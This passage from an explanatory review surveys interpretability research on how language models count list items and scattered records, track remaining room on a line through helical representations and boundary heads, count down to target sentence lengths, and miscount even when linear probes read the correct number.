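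This is a delay of roughly 1.4 layers for each additional item, as one would expect if each number depends on the one before it. At that rate, the model would run out of layers at around 17 items. Hasani and colleagues similarly conclude that a model's depth limits how far it can count.

The delay could also occur because the hidden states for larger counts lie closer together. The model may need more layers to separate 8 from 9 than 1 from 2, even if it computes both numbers in parallel. The continued-counting results favour a chain, at least when the question comes first, but comparing models with very different numbers of layers would be a better test.

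Hasani and colleagues could also change the count by adding a vector. They averaged the hidden states at the third item and at the sixth item separately over many lists, then added the difference to the hidden states at the third item of a new list, in layers 21 to 26 at once. The model then tended to answer as if three more items had appeared. When they computed the vectors from lists of fruit and applied them to lists of animals, the model gave the intended number 68% of the time on average, so part of the count doesn't depend on what the model is counting.

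### Records scattered through a long text

Shan and colleagues gave models a harder counting task, in which the items were neither separated by commas nor evenly spaced. They inserted 1 to 20 records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", at random places in a series of essays and asked how many records the text contained. The texts were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. They tested 12 models or pairs of models, each with 30 texts per condition.

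Even in the shortest texts, the median accuracy of direct answers fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Accuracy didn't always fall steadily as the texts got longer. With 20 records, Google's Gemma-4-31B got 0 of 30 texts right at 5,000 tokens, 21 at 8,000 and 0 at 15,000, and the researchers don't know why.

Qwen3-8B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B were then tested on texts of about 10,000 tokens containing 1 to 10 records. If the models keep a running count, their hidden states at the end of each record should encode the number of records so far. A linear probe predicted this number on new texts with an R² of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma. But a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the hidden states for each number and assigns a new state to the closest average, identified the exact number for only 46% of records in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, compared with 10%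 for guessing.

The two measures agree better than they seem to. Low numbers are more common in the test, because every text has a first record but only one in ten has a tenth, and the variance of the running number is 6. The probe's typical error in Qwen is therefore

$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.910) \times 6} \approx 0.73$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, such a probe rounds to the right number about half the time. For Gemma, the same calculation gives a typical error of 1.02, which rounds to the right number 38% of the time. So by both measures, the estimate is roughly right but usually not exact.

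The average hidden states for the ten numbers lie in order along a smooth curve, and three directions account for about 98% of the variation between them. The states for individual records are spread widely around this curve and overlap. In the fruit lists, by contrast, CountScope read the exact number at each identical item with a probability of at least 0.84. A model might also get a rough number from position, since later records tend to be further into the text. Shan and colleagues' readouts don't distinguish between counting records and using their position.

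They also tried to steer the count, partly because Hasani and colleagues had succeeded. They took ten three-record texts that each model had counted correctly, and pushed the states of the last record along the probe's direction. Gemma's answers never changed. In Qwen, pushing towards a higher number changed seven answers across two layers, but six of these fell from 3 to 2. Random pushes also lowered the answers.

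This failure is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used only ten short counts per model, changed one layer at a time, and used a direction that was good for reading the number. Hasani and colleagues changed six layers at once and shifted the states by the actual difference between the states at two positions. A fair comparison would apply their method to the scattered records.

### What a direct answer draws on

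Shan and colleagues found attention heads at the answer position that attend to many of the records at once. They call these broad retrieval heads, after the retrieval heads that other researchers had found to fetch facts from long texts. To rank the heads, they used a score that rewards both the amount of attention on records and its spread. If *M* is the share of a head's attention that goes to records and *p*ⱼ is the part of *M* that goes to record *j*, the score is

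$$B = \frac{M\,e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j$$

The term *e*ᴴ acts as the number of records the head attends to. For example, a head that splits 60% of its attention equally among ten records has *e*ᴴ = 10 and a score of 0.6. If it gives the same 60% to a single record, *e*ᴴ is 1 and the score is 0.06. By this measure, the 32 best heads in Qwen and the 6 best in Gemma covered about 80% of the records.

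Switching off these heads at the answer position changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. Direct answers therefore depend on attention to the records, though Gemma can get much of the information in other ways.

Broad attention is consistent with the model adding up the records at the end, but it doesn't rule out a stored count. Hasani and colleagues' results suggest that the answer follows the largest number in the list, and a model would also have to attend to many items to find that number.

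Activation patching gives better evidence against a stored count. Shan and colleagues replaced every record with ordinary text of the same length, then restored the records' original hidden states at one layer. Restoring them at the first layer reduced the error in the count by about half the true count. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, which suggests that by then other positions hold the information. But restoring only the last token of each record, where the researchers had read the running number, hardly changed the count, so that number alone is not enough to produce the answer.

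When the hidden state at the answer position was copied at the last layer from one text into another with a different count, Qwen gave the first text's count in 95.8% of cases and Gemma did so in all cases. The model computes its output directly from the last layer's state, so this confirms where the answer ends up but shows little about how the model counted.

The state at the answer position is more informative in earlier layers, where neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as they grow. The spread of the states, relative to the distance between the average states for neighbouring counts, is about eight times as large near 9 as near 2, mostly because the averages move closer together. An attention average would produce the same pattern, but Shan and colleagues did not show that the model uses one.

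How the model represents the count at this position also depends on what the records are about. In Qwen, a classifier trained on texts about cities identified the count in 67% of new texts about cities, but only 50% of texts about flowers. In Gemma, accuracy fell from 58% to 43%.

### Counting with a written list

Letting the models write before answering raised their accuracy, averaged over all lengths and counts, from 45% to 97% for Qwen3-8B and from 29% to 79% for Gemma-4-E4B. The models usually listed the records one by one, and at each step certain attention heads attended mainly to the next record.

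The running number is also clearer in the written list. In 30 texts with ten records each, Shan and colleagues found that a nearest-centroid classifier identified the number for 98% of the items Qwen wrote, compared with 46% of records in the original text when Qwen answered directly. But they had chosen complete, correct lists in which Qwen numbered every item, so the classifier may have relied on the written numbers. Across the full set of texts, which included other formats and wrong answers, it identified the number for 58.9% of Qwen's written items and 71.8% of Gemma's.

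Lists without written numbers provide a better test. Copying the hidden states of one item over those of the item before it tended to make the model skip a record. If the sixth item is copied over the fifth, for example, the next city should be the seventh on the list. This happened in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, and nearly all of these lists continued correctly from there. The copied states also contain the city's name, so the model may have used that name instead of a number to find the next record.

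Once the model has written the list, it no longer needs the original records. Removing the records' hidden states left accuracy unchanged at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while removing the written list's hidden states cut it to 1% and 15%. To answer directly, a model has to combine all the records in one pass, but if it writes a list first, it can find them one at a time and then count the items in a short, regular text.

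### Do models run out of numbers?

Another explanation is that a model has learned only a limited number of internal states that stand for counts. Dai and Fan proposed this in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* in May 2026, after asking 126 versions of language models to count repeated letters, as in "a, a, a". Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 letters and soon began to repeat answers such as 60 and 100. A linear readout of the count also stopped working at about the point where the answers failed.

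The later version of this work, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), covers more models and gives a different account of the limit. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, some both with and without written reasoning. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length of the longest list for which it gives the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

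The way models fail gives some support to the idea of a limited supply. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as length increased by a tenth of the model's capacity. If the only problem were an error that grew in proportion to the count, length would have to increase fivefold to produce the same fall.

Other results are hard to explain if each count has its own state and the states run out:

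- Changing the separator can change the capacity several times over. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter "a" up to 89 with commas, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). A single supply of counts would not depend on punctuation.
- Gemini 3.7 Flash often answered exactly 100 too low once it had passed its limit, and the last digit stayed right. A model that had simply run out of states should lose the whole number. However, this model reasons before it answers, so the error could have occurred in its written reasoning.
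- In the early layers of six models with downloadable weights, a linear readout kept rising with the true count after the answers had failed, although more slowly than before.

When models differ widely, the choice of separator affects capacity less than the choice of model does. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of letter and separator, the model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity and the combination for 6%. Among the six downloadable models, which have similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the combination for 30%.

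Dai and Fan also tested whether other tasks use the same capacity as counting. They asked two models to count while doing a second task, and repeated each condition five times. Following a chain of pointers reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value. A task with coloured grids reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%, but a control text of the same length reduced it to 91%, and the difference could be due to chance. The other tasks had no clear effect beyond that of the controls, so there is little evidence that counting shares its capacity with other tasks.

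Their experiments on hidden states do support the continued-counting result. They copied the states of the last 8 to 12 items from one sequence into another, then added more items to the second sequence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b continued counting exactly from the copied number in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. In three of the six models, shifting the count at all item positions from the middle layers onward also changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. It had no effect on the answer in the other three.

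The sequences consisted of one repeated item, so the copied states could have held a length instead of a count. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with others, they could read the count and the total length separately from the hidden states, along nearly independent directions. But the models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even for counts they handled well when the items were identical. Models may therefore depend heavily on count and length rising together in a uniform list.

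### Short lists and long texts

All of the studies find a number that rises along the list and becomes harder to read or use as it grows. They disagree about whether the model's answer depends on that number, but they tested this on very different inputs. Hasani and colleagues used lists of up to nine words separated by single commas. In their main experiments, Shan and colleagues placed up to ten records in 10,000 tokens of essays, so a record was often a thousand or more tokens from the previous one. Passing an exact number from one record to the next is much harder over that distance.

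Whether the question comes before or after the text doesn't explain the difference by itself. Shan and colleagues told the models what to count before the text and asked for the count afterwards, which should have made a running count easier to keep. In a separate check, they removed the opening instructions, and the average states for each number barely changed. The rough number therefore seems to form whether or not the model is told beforehand to count.

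A model may hold several rough or exact numbers, at words, commas and the answer position, and rely on whichever was most useful in training for that kind of text. A split between keeping a running count in short lists and adding up records in long texts is also too simple. Even in the fruit lists, copied items rarely continued the count when the question came last, and the number at the last item was usually wrong in longer lists of different words.

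Researchers could test this by adding more and more filler text between the identical words in a list and repeating the continued-counting experiment at each distance. If copied items stop continuing the count while the model's answers stay accurate, the model has another way to count. If the answers become inaccurate at the same distance that copied items stop continuing the count, the model probably uses a running count throughout and loses it when the items are too far apart.

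## How does a model track how much room is left on a line?

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines with a fixed maximum width. To model such text, a language model has to predict a line break wherever the next word would run past the limit, so it needs to count characters. This is hard because each token enters the model as an arbitrary label that doesn't show how many characters it has.

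*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the room left on a line. Suppose a document has lines of up to 80 characters, the current line has 74, and the next word is "aluminum". The line has room for 6 more characters, but a space and eight letters take 9, so the model should predict a line break. The word "tin" would fit because it takes only 4, including the space. The model has to infer the 80-character limit, which appears nowhere in the text, from earlier lines.

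To test Haiku, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model gave line breaks a high probability in the right places at every width.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding already contains information about its length, so the model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break. Although attention averages, a head can compute a sum if the newline token, which marks the line break, takes up the unused attention. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head of this kind. It gives each later token a fixed weight α and leaves the rest for the newline, whose value vector is zero. If token *t* has ℓₜ characters and the value vector ℓₜ*u*, the head's output after *j* tokens is

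$$y = (1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{j}\ell_t\,u = \alpha\,c\,u$$

where *c* is the number of characters so far. With α = 1/20 and 74 characters in 16 tokens, the newline keeps a weight of 4/20 and the output is 3.7*u*. This head can only count up to 20 tokens, because by then the newline has no weight left to give up.

In Haiku, different attention heads cover different stretches of the line. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. After that, it writes about 40, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each, and adjusts this down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. For a line of 74 characters, this head can indicate only that the line is already fairly long,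 so heads that cover later stretches have to supply the rest of the count.

The character count starts as an estimate based on the number of tokens, and the attention heads then correct this estimate for token length. Five heads in the first layer predict the number of characters with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer's heads use the first layer's estimate as well as the token lengths. MLPs contribute much less to the count, so the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

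Haiku seems to measure line width in a similar way, partly with other heads. At each newline token, it stores the number of characters since the previous newline. The widths of earlier lines usually differ a little because words rarely end exactly at the limit, and Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines them.

### A count that follows a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between them, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. A linear probe on an early layer still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A probe can do this well on a curve if the position along one direction rises fairly steadily with the count.

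The researchers also found ten features that are each active over part of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, so the model distinguishes large counts less precisely. A set of classifiers trained to pick the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters at this early stage. The model's estimate becomes more precise over the next few layers.

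To test whether Haiku uses the curve, they removed the curve's main directions from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, and changed little elsewhere. Removing random directions did not have this effect.

They then changed the count in a particular text. Its lines had up to 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". With μ꜀ for the average hidden state at count *c*, the edit was

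$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, for many values of *c*. Making it only in the six directions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This supports a causal claim, although predicting whether the model breaks the line is less specific than predicting a new number.

### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

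Later layers have to distinguish 74 characters from 75 despite noise in the hidden states. If the model represents counts as points along a straight line in its hidden states, the distance between neighbouring counts can grow only if the whole line gets longer. If the counts start near zero, the vector for 150 has to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences in vector length badly, partly because of layer normalisation.

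A simple calculation shows how much a curve helps. Suppose that no vector may be longer than 1 and that the model has to represent 150 counts:

| Arrangement | Directions needed | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, with one turn and five turns | 4 | 0.151 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.414 |

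The third arrangement places the count *n* at

$$v(n)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{150},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{150},\ \cos\tfrac{10\pi n}{150},\ \sin\tfrac{10\pi n}{150}\right)$$

A curve that combines a fast circle and a slow circle separates neighbouring counts about eleven times as well as the straight line, using only four directions. Most of this separation comes from the fast circle. Counts that are 30 apart share a position on the fast circle but have different positions on the slow one. The counts 1 and 150 still end up side by side. Adding a direction that rises with the count, as in a helix, would separate them.

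The disadvantage is that some distant counts become more alike. In this example, the similarity between two counts that differ by *d* is

$$v(n)\cdot v(n+d)=\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{150}+\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{10\pi d}{150}$$

The similarity between the vectors for two counts is 0.99 for neighbours, −0.10 for counts 15 apart and 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a fainter version of the same rise and fall in Haiku, which they call ringing. They show that it appears whenever vectors that resemble only their close neighbours are fitted as well as possible into a few dimensions. If the counts lie on a closed loop, the best fit keeps the strongest Fourier waves and drops the rest.

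They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with similar ringing. These arguments explain why a curve would be useful, but the researchers did not derive the curve from how Haiku was trained.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model now has the character count at the current token and the line width at an earlier newline. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two. Each head turns the count's curve so that a count matches a slightly larger width. On a single circle with frequency ω, the match between a count *i* and a width *k* would be

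$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

The head attends most strongly to the newline when *k* − *i* = ε, where *k* is the line width and *i* is the number of characters on the line so far. If ε is 6, this happens at 74 characters on an 80-character line and at 94 on a 100-character line. One head can therefore detect the end of a line at any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the heads' weights. In the hidden states, the directions for count and width are only weakly similar, with a maximum similarity of about 0.25. After a boundary head's weights transform them, the similarity is close to 1 for the matching pairs. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

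A single head still leaves some distances ambiguous, because its response rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. The model combines about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output lies along a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. Removing these two dimensions again mainly harmed newline predictions, and replacing the average for the true distance with the average for another distance raised or lowered the probability of a line break.

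The researchers argue that comparing the character count with the line width also requires a curve, because if both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them. The score for 74 characters on an 80-character line would be 74 × 80 = 5,920, while 60 characters on a 100-character line would score 6,000, even though the first line has 6 characters left and the second has 40. However, a head that can also use a constant value could compute the count minus the width, *i* − *k*, which rises as the end of the line approaches. The stronger argument for the curve is therefore that it separates neighbouring counts better.

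### Does the next word fit?

To decide whether to break a line, the model needs a prediction of the next word as well as the room left. In the "aluminum" text, it makes that prediction before it outputs anything. A feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching boundary both activate a third feature, which raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word would just fit.

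Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the room left on the line and the length of the next token along two directions that are almost perpendicular, like the axes of a graph. In the example of the 80-character line, the room is 6 and the length is 9, counting the space, so the token doesn't fit. All the points where the length is greater than the room lie on one side of a straight line, so a weighted sum of the two values is enough to decide whether a token fits.

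Gurnee and colleagues built this rule from averaged hidden states and tested it on real text. For a random place where a line break belonged and a random place where one didn't, the rule scored the first higher 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The rule covers only the next token, and the researchers say they don't know how the model handles words that take several tokens.

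Haiku doesn't seem to use a more general method of considering every possible next word and giving the newline the probability of those that don't fit. Its predictions at the end of a line differed considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

### Inputs that mislead the count

If Haiku counts from the last newline, another symbol that the same attention heads attend to should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues found such a symbol, "@@", in the output of git, a program that tracks changes to files. Git uses "@@" to mark the start of a changed section, and a line's real text can begin after it. Some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@".

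The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line. The heads then split their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. "@@" also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the options.

They then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Before the insertion, the newline had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this somewhat but left the newline as the most likely token. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly symbols from computer code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to lower its probability more.

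This result is useful because the researchers predicted an error from the mechanism and then produced it by changing only the text. It doesn't prove that the miscount alone caused the error, since symbols from code could also lead the model to predict a different kind of text.

### The same curve in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in models with downloadable weights. They used 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters and measured how often a newline was the model's top prediction where a line should end:

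| Model | Line ends predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe's R² | Variation within three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75%, depending on model size | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on model size | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

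Most of these models, like Haiku, represent counts along a smooth curve in a few dimensions. The curve is clearest somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, and never in the first two layers. Size alone doesn't explain which models can break lines. The largest GPT-2 predicts 20% of line ends, while Pythia-410m predicts 64% with about a quarter as many parameters. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more.

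Sinii and Balagansky describe their probing as correlational, and the table shows that how well a probe reads a model's count doesn't always match how well the model breaks lines. A probe reads the count about equally well in the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts line ends far more often. Gemma-3-4B breaks lines well, although a linear probe has difficulty reading its count.

In three of the models, Sinii and Balagansky found that the curve makes one turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. This period could come from the analysis instead of the model, because the method they used to find the main directions often turns a smooth path into waves that match the path's length. They tested no other line width.

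*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) tested whether the curve affects line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main directions at layer 5 made the model miss the correct width by much more, while removing three random directions had little effect. This reproduces the ablation result from Haiku in an open model.

They also trained the model to make its curve more like a perfect helix, without ever training it on where to break lines. The table compares this with ordinary training on line breaks:

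| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error, in characters | How well a perfect helix fits (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

A more regular helix therefore came with better line breaking, but it doesn't fully explain the improvement. Ordinary training reduced the error further, even though it barely changed the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix part of the hidden state from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9.

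Some of the original model's difficulty may come from inferring the line width rather than from counting. When it had only one to three earlier lines to infer the width from, its average error was 32.9 characters. Ordinary training reduced this to 6.8.

### Counting down to the end of a sentence

A model needs a similar comparison when someone asks it to "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied such requests in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model almost always wrote the right number of words when the target was 10 or fewer. When the target was 24 words, its median error was still less than 4 words.

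The researchers used activation patching to find where the model keeps the target length. Suppose the model starts an 8-word sentence and a 12-word sentence with the same seven words. They stop the longer sentence after those seven words and replace the hidden state at "-word" in its prompt with the one from the same position in the 8-word prompt. If the model then predicts "telescope", the last word of the 8-word sentence, it is ending the sentence at eight words. Patching had a strong effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none in later layers, so later positions must read the target length by layer 18.

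Three attention heads in layer 18 moved much more information from "-word" to the sentence than the other heads in that layer. One was strongest early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end. Their combined output rose smoothly until just before the last word, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. They chose these heads by the size of their outputs. Showing that the model loses track of the length when the heads are switched off would be stronger evidence that it relies on them.

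The model can also infer a target length. When a prompt contains two random strings of 40 characters, the model tends to end a third at about the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt whose strings were 10 to 24 characters long. The model then usually predicted the end of the third string at about the shorter length. The closing marks therefore hold the length the model uses, much as newlines hold the line width in Haiku.

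The comparison also looks similar in the two models. In two of Llama's three countdown heads, the query for a position in the string most closely matches the key for a string of about that length. The third is skewed slightly towards longer lengths. The queries and keys lie along matching curves and show the same ringing as in Haiku. The evidence for this similarity comes from observing the heads without changing them.

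To look for other uses of the heads, the researchers built probes from the output of layer 18's attention at a given distance from the end of a sentence. They ran these on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes became active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and cryptographic hashes, and while the model wrote haiku. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not test whether the model needs the heads in each case.

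*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Qwen3-32B's hidden states can estimate how many tokens remain in a whole answer. On maths problems, its average error was 33 tokens, compared with 86 for always guessing the median. A related probe estimates the answer's total length before the model starts to write, but a simpler predictor that used only the prompt's length and words achieved about half of that probe's improvement. Such probes may therefore be partly detecting the kind of question rather than a running count of the tokens left.

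## Why do models give the wrong count when a probe can read the right one?

When Qwen2.5-32B counts a list of 11 common words, it answers correctly 5% of the time, yet a linear probe on its last layer reads the right number 85% of the time. With 15 words, the probe is right 93% of the time and the model is always wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues found a gap between probe and model accuracy in all seven chat models they tested.

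Three other studies from 2026 report similar gaps. Datta and colleagues asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used lists that repeat one word, such as "apple apple apple". Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked how many cats a short passage mentions. All four studies conclude that the models have the right count but fail to express it, and each proposes a different cause:

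| Study | Models | Direct answers | Probe | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, from 2B to 9B | Near 33%, the same as guessing | Above 80% at the word's last token | Late components suppress the right answer |
| Venkatesh | Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, from 1B to 7B | Three of five models miscount ten words | R² of at least 0.95 where the wrong answer forms | An MLP at 85–93% of the model's depth writes a fixed number |
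| Garcia | Mainly Qwen3-8B | 13.7%, choosing among nine digits | 98.7% | The output layer can't read the direction that holds the count |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Seven chat models, from 14B to 72B | 30% to 89% | 92% to 98% | Late errors that differ between models |

Hasani and colleagues also recovered counts from the hidden states that vision-language models use for parts of an image.

### Each model has its own wrong answers

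If models miscounted because attention blurs long lists, they should all fail in roughly the same way. To test this, Ait Hou and colleagues gave every model the same 1,300 lists. There were 20 lists for each length from 3 to 15 in each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. The table shows accuracy on common words, in per cent:

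| Model | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Mistakes at all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 | Often a nearby even number |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 95 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 | 89% too high |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94% too low, most often 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99% too low |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% too low, often 11, 8 or 9 |

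Blurred attention could explain the steady decline in Llama's accuracy, but not why Qwen2.5-32B gets every list of 10 items right, almost none of 11 and most of 12. The models' error patterns are so distinctive that a classifier given 40 wrong answers could identify which of the seven models had produced them with 93% accuracy.

Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-32B both do better on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15, so Ait Hou and colleagues put them in the same group. But nearly all of Gemma's advantage on even lengths comes from lists of 10. Its average accuracy across the five kinds of list was 62% for lists of 10, but only 13% for lists of 12 and 14% for lists of 14, compared with 8% to 10% for the odd lengths. Gemma seems to be biased towards the number 10, rather than towards even numbers in general as Qwen is.

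Some of these habits begin before chat training. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on common words of the three even lengths than on those of the three odd lengths. In the chat version, the difference was 77 points.

Models in the other studies also tend to default to particular numbers. Datta and colleagues used 10,000 questions whose correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. The base versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B gave each answer about equally often. When Venkatesh asked for the number of apples in a list of ten, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. These answers stay the same over a range of counts, but above about 30 repetitions they drift upwards, and those of Llama-3.2-3B pass 40.

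Small changes in format can remove the errors. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly once commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. Venkatesh reports in one place that commas also fixed Qwen2.5-1.5B's count, but in another that no separator did. Qwen3-8B got only 7.2% of Garcia's main questions right when it answered freely, but 88.7% right on a more varied set of everyday passages in chat format. A model that fails on one format may therefore count correctly on another.

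### Do tokens hide what the model has to count?

Tokenization is a common explanation for miscounted letters. A model may receive "strawberry" as one or two arbitrary labels, so it can count the r's only if it has learned how those tokens are spelled. Probing by Datta and colleagues suggests that models learn a good deal about spelling. A probe on the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B could read, with more than 90% accuracy, how often a letter occurs in a single token, even for tokens the probe hadn't been trained on.

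Models also made more errors on words with more tokens, but this alone doesn't show that tokenization causes the errors. A model that always answered "1" would show the same pattern, because words with more tokens tend to be longer, and longer words are more likely to contain a letter more than once.

The same tendency could also explain why Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels and on letters at the start or end of a word. Vowels often occur more than once, and a letter that both starts and ends a word must occur at least twice. Llama, which answers almost at random, stayed near chance for all these groups. To find out whether tokens matter, researchers would need to compare words with the same letter count but different numbers of tokens.

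For lists, more tokens don't mean more errors. All seven models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested were more accurate on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although a random string takes about four times as many tokens. Qwen2.5-32B did worst on lists in several languages, getting about 45% right, compared with 92% for random strings, even though the random strings in the example lists take more than twice as many tokens. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may outweigh any harm from the extra tokens.

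Another test used lists with one two-word item, such as "new york", so that a model counting the pieces between spaces would get one too many. With an even number of items, Qwen2.5-32B gave the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of pieces at most 12.5% of the time. Lists of 10 items contain 11 pieces, and Qwen usually answers 12 when it counts 11 things, so its answer of 10 suggests that it was counting items. Qwen answered 12 for 85% of the lists of 11 items, but they contain 12 pieces, so this result doesn't distinguish counting pieces from its usual mistake.

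### What could the probes be reading?

A high probe score is weak evidence that a model represents the count if the length of the text predicts the count equally well. Venkatesh's design has this problem. Each probe used 13 prompts, one for each number of repetitions from 3 to 15, and the prompts differed only in how often the word appeared, so the position of the last token predicts the count exactly. Venkatesh checked that every word in the lists was one token, which rules out merged words as the cause of the errors but also guarantees that length increases with the count.

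The probe's R² was −0.17 before the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B and above 0.99 after it. The first figure has a simple explanation. Before any layer has run, the last token has the same vector in every prompt, so the probe can only predict the average of the 12 prompts it trained on. Testing each of the 13 prompts in this way gives

$$R^2 = 1-\left(\frac{13}{12}\right)^2 \approx -0.17$$

The jump shows that the first layer brings in information about the list. Llama adds position during attention, so information about length would also appear at that layer.

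In reply, Venkatesh compares repeated words, which Llama-3.2-1B miscounts, with different words, which it counts correctly. In the middle layers, the probe's average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words. This is evidence that the model's miscounts don't come from an imprecise representation of the count. But a probe reading a length signal instead would also be more accurate when nothing else in the list changes.

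In a list of nine apples and one banana, the number of apples differs from the length of the list. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10 when asked how many apples were in such a list. It counts ten apples correctly, but its correct answers on uniform lists may depend partly on their length. Venkatesh did not train probes to read the correct count, 9, from these mixed lists.

Ait Hou and colleagues used far more data, but their main probes have the same weakness because they trained and tested them on common single-token words. Testing the probes on the other kinds of list could resolve this. They mention such a test in their methods, but their discussion of the probe results gives no score for it.

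They address a different objection, that the cases where the probe is right and the model wrong might mean nothing special. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe is right 92.3% of the time and the model is wrong 29.6% of the time. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would happen together in

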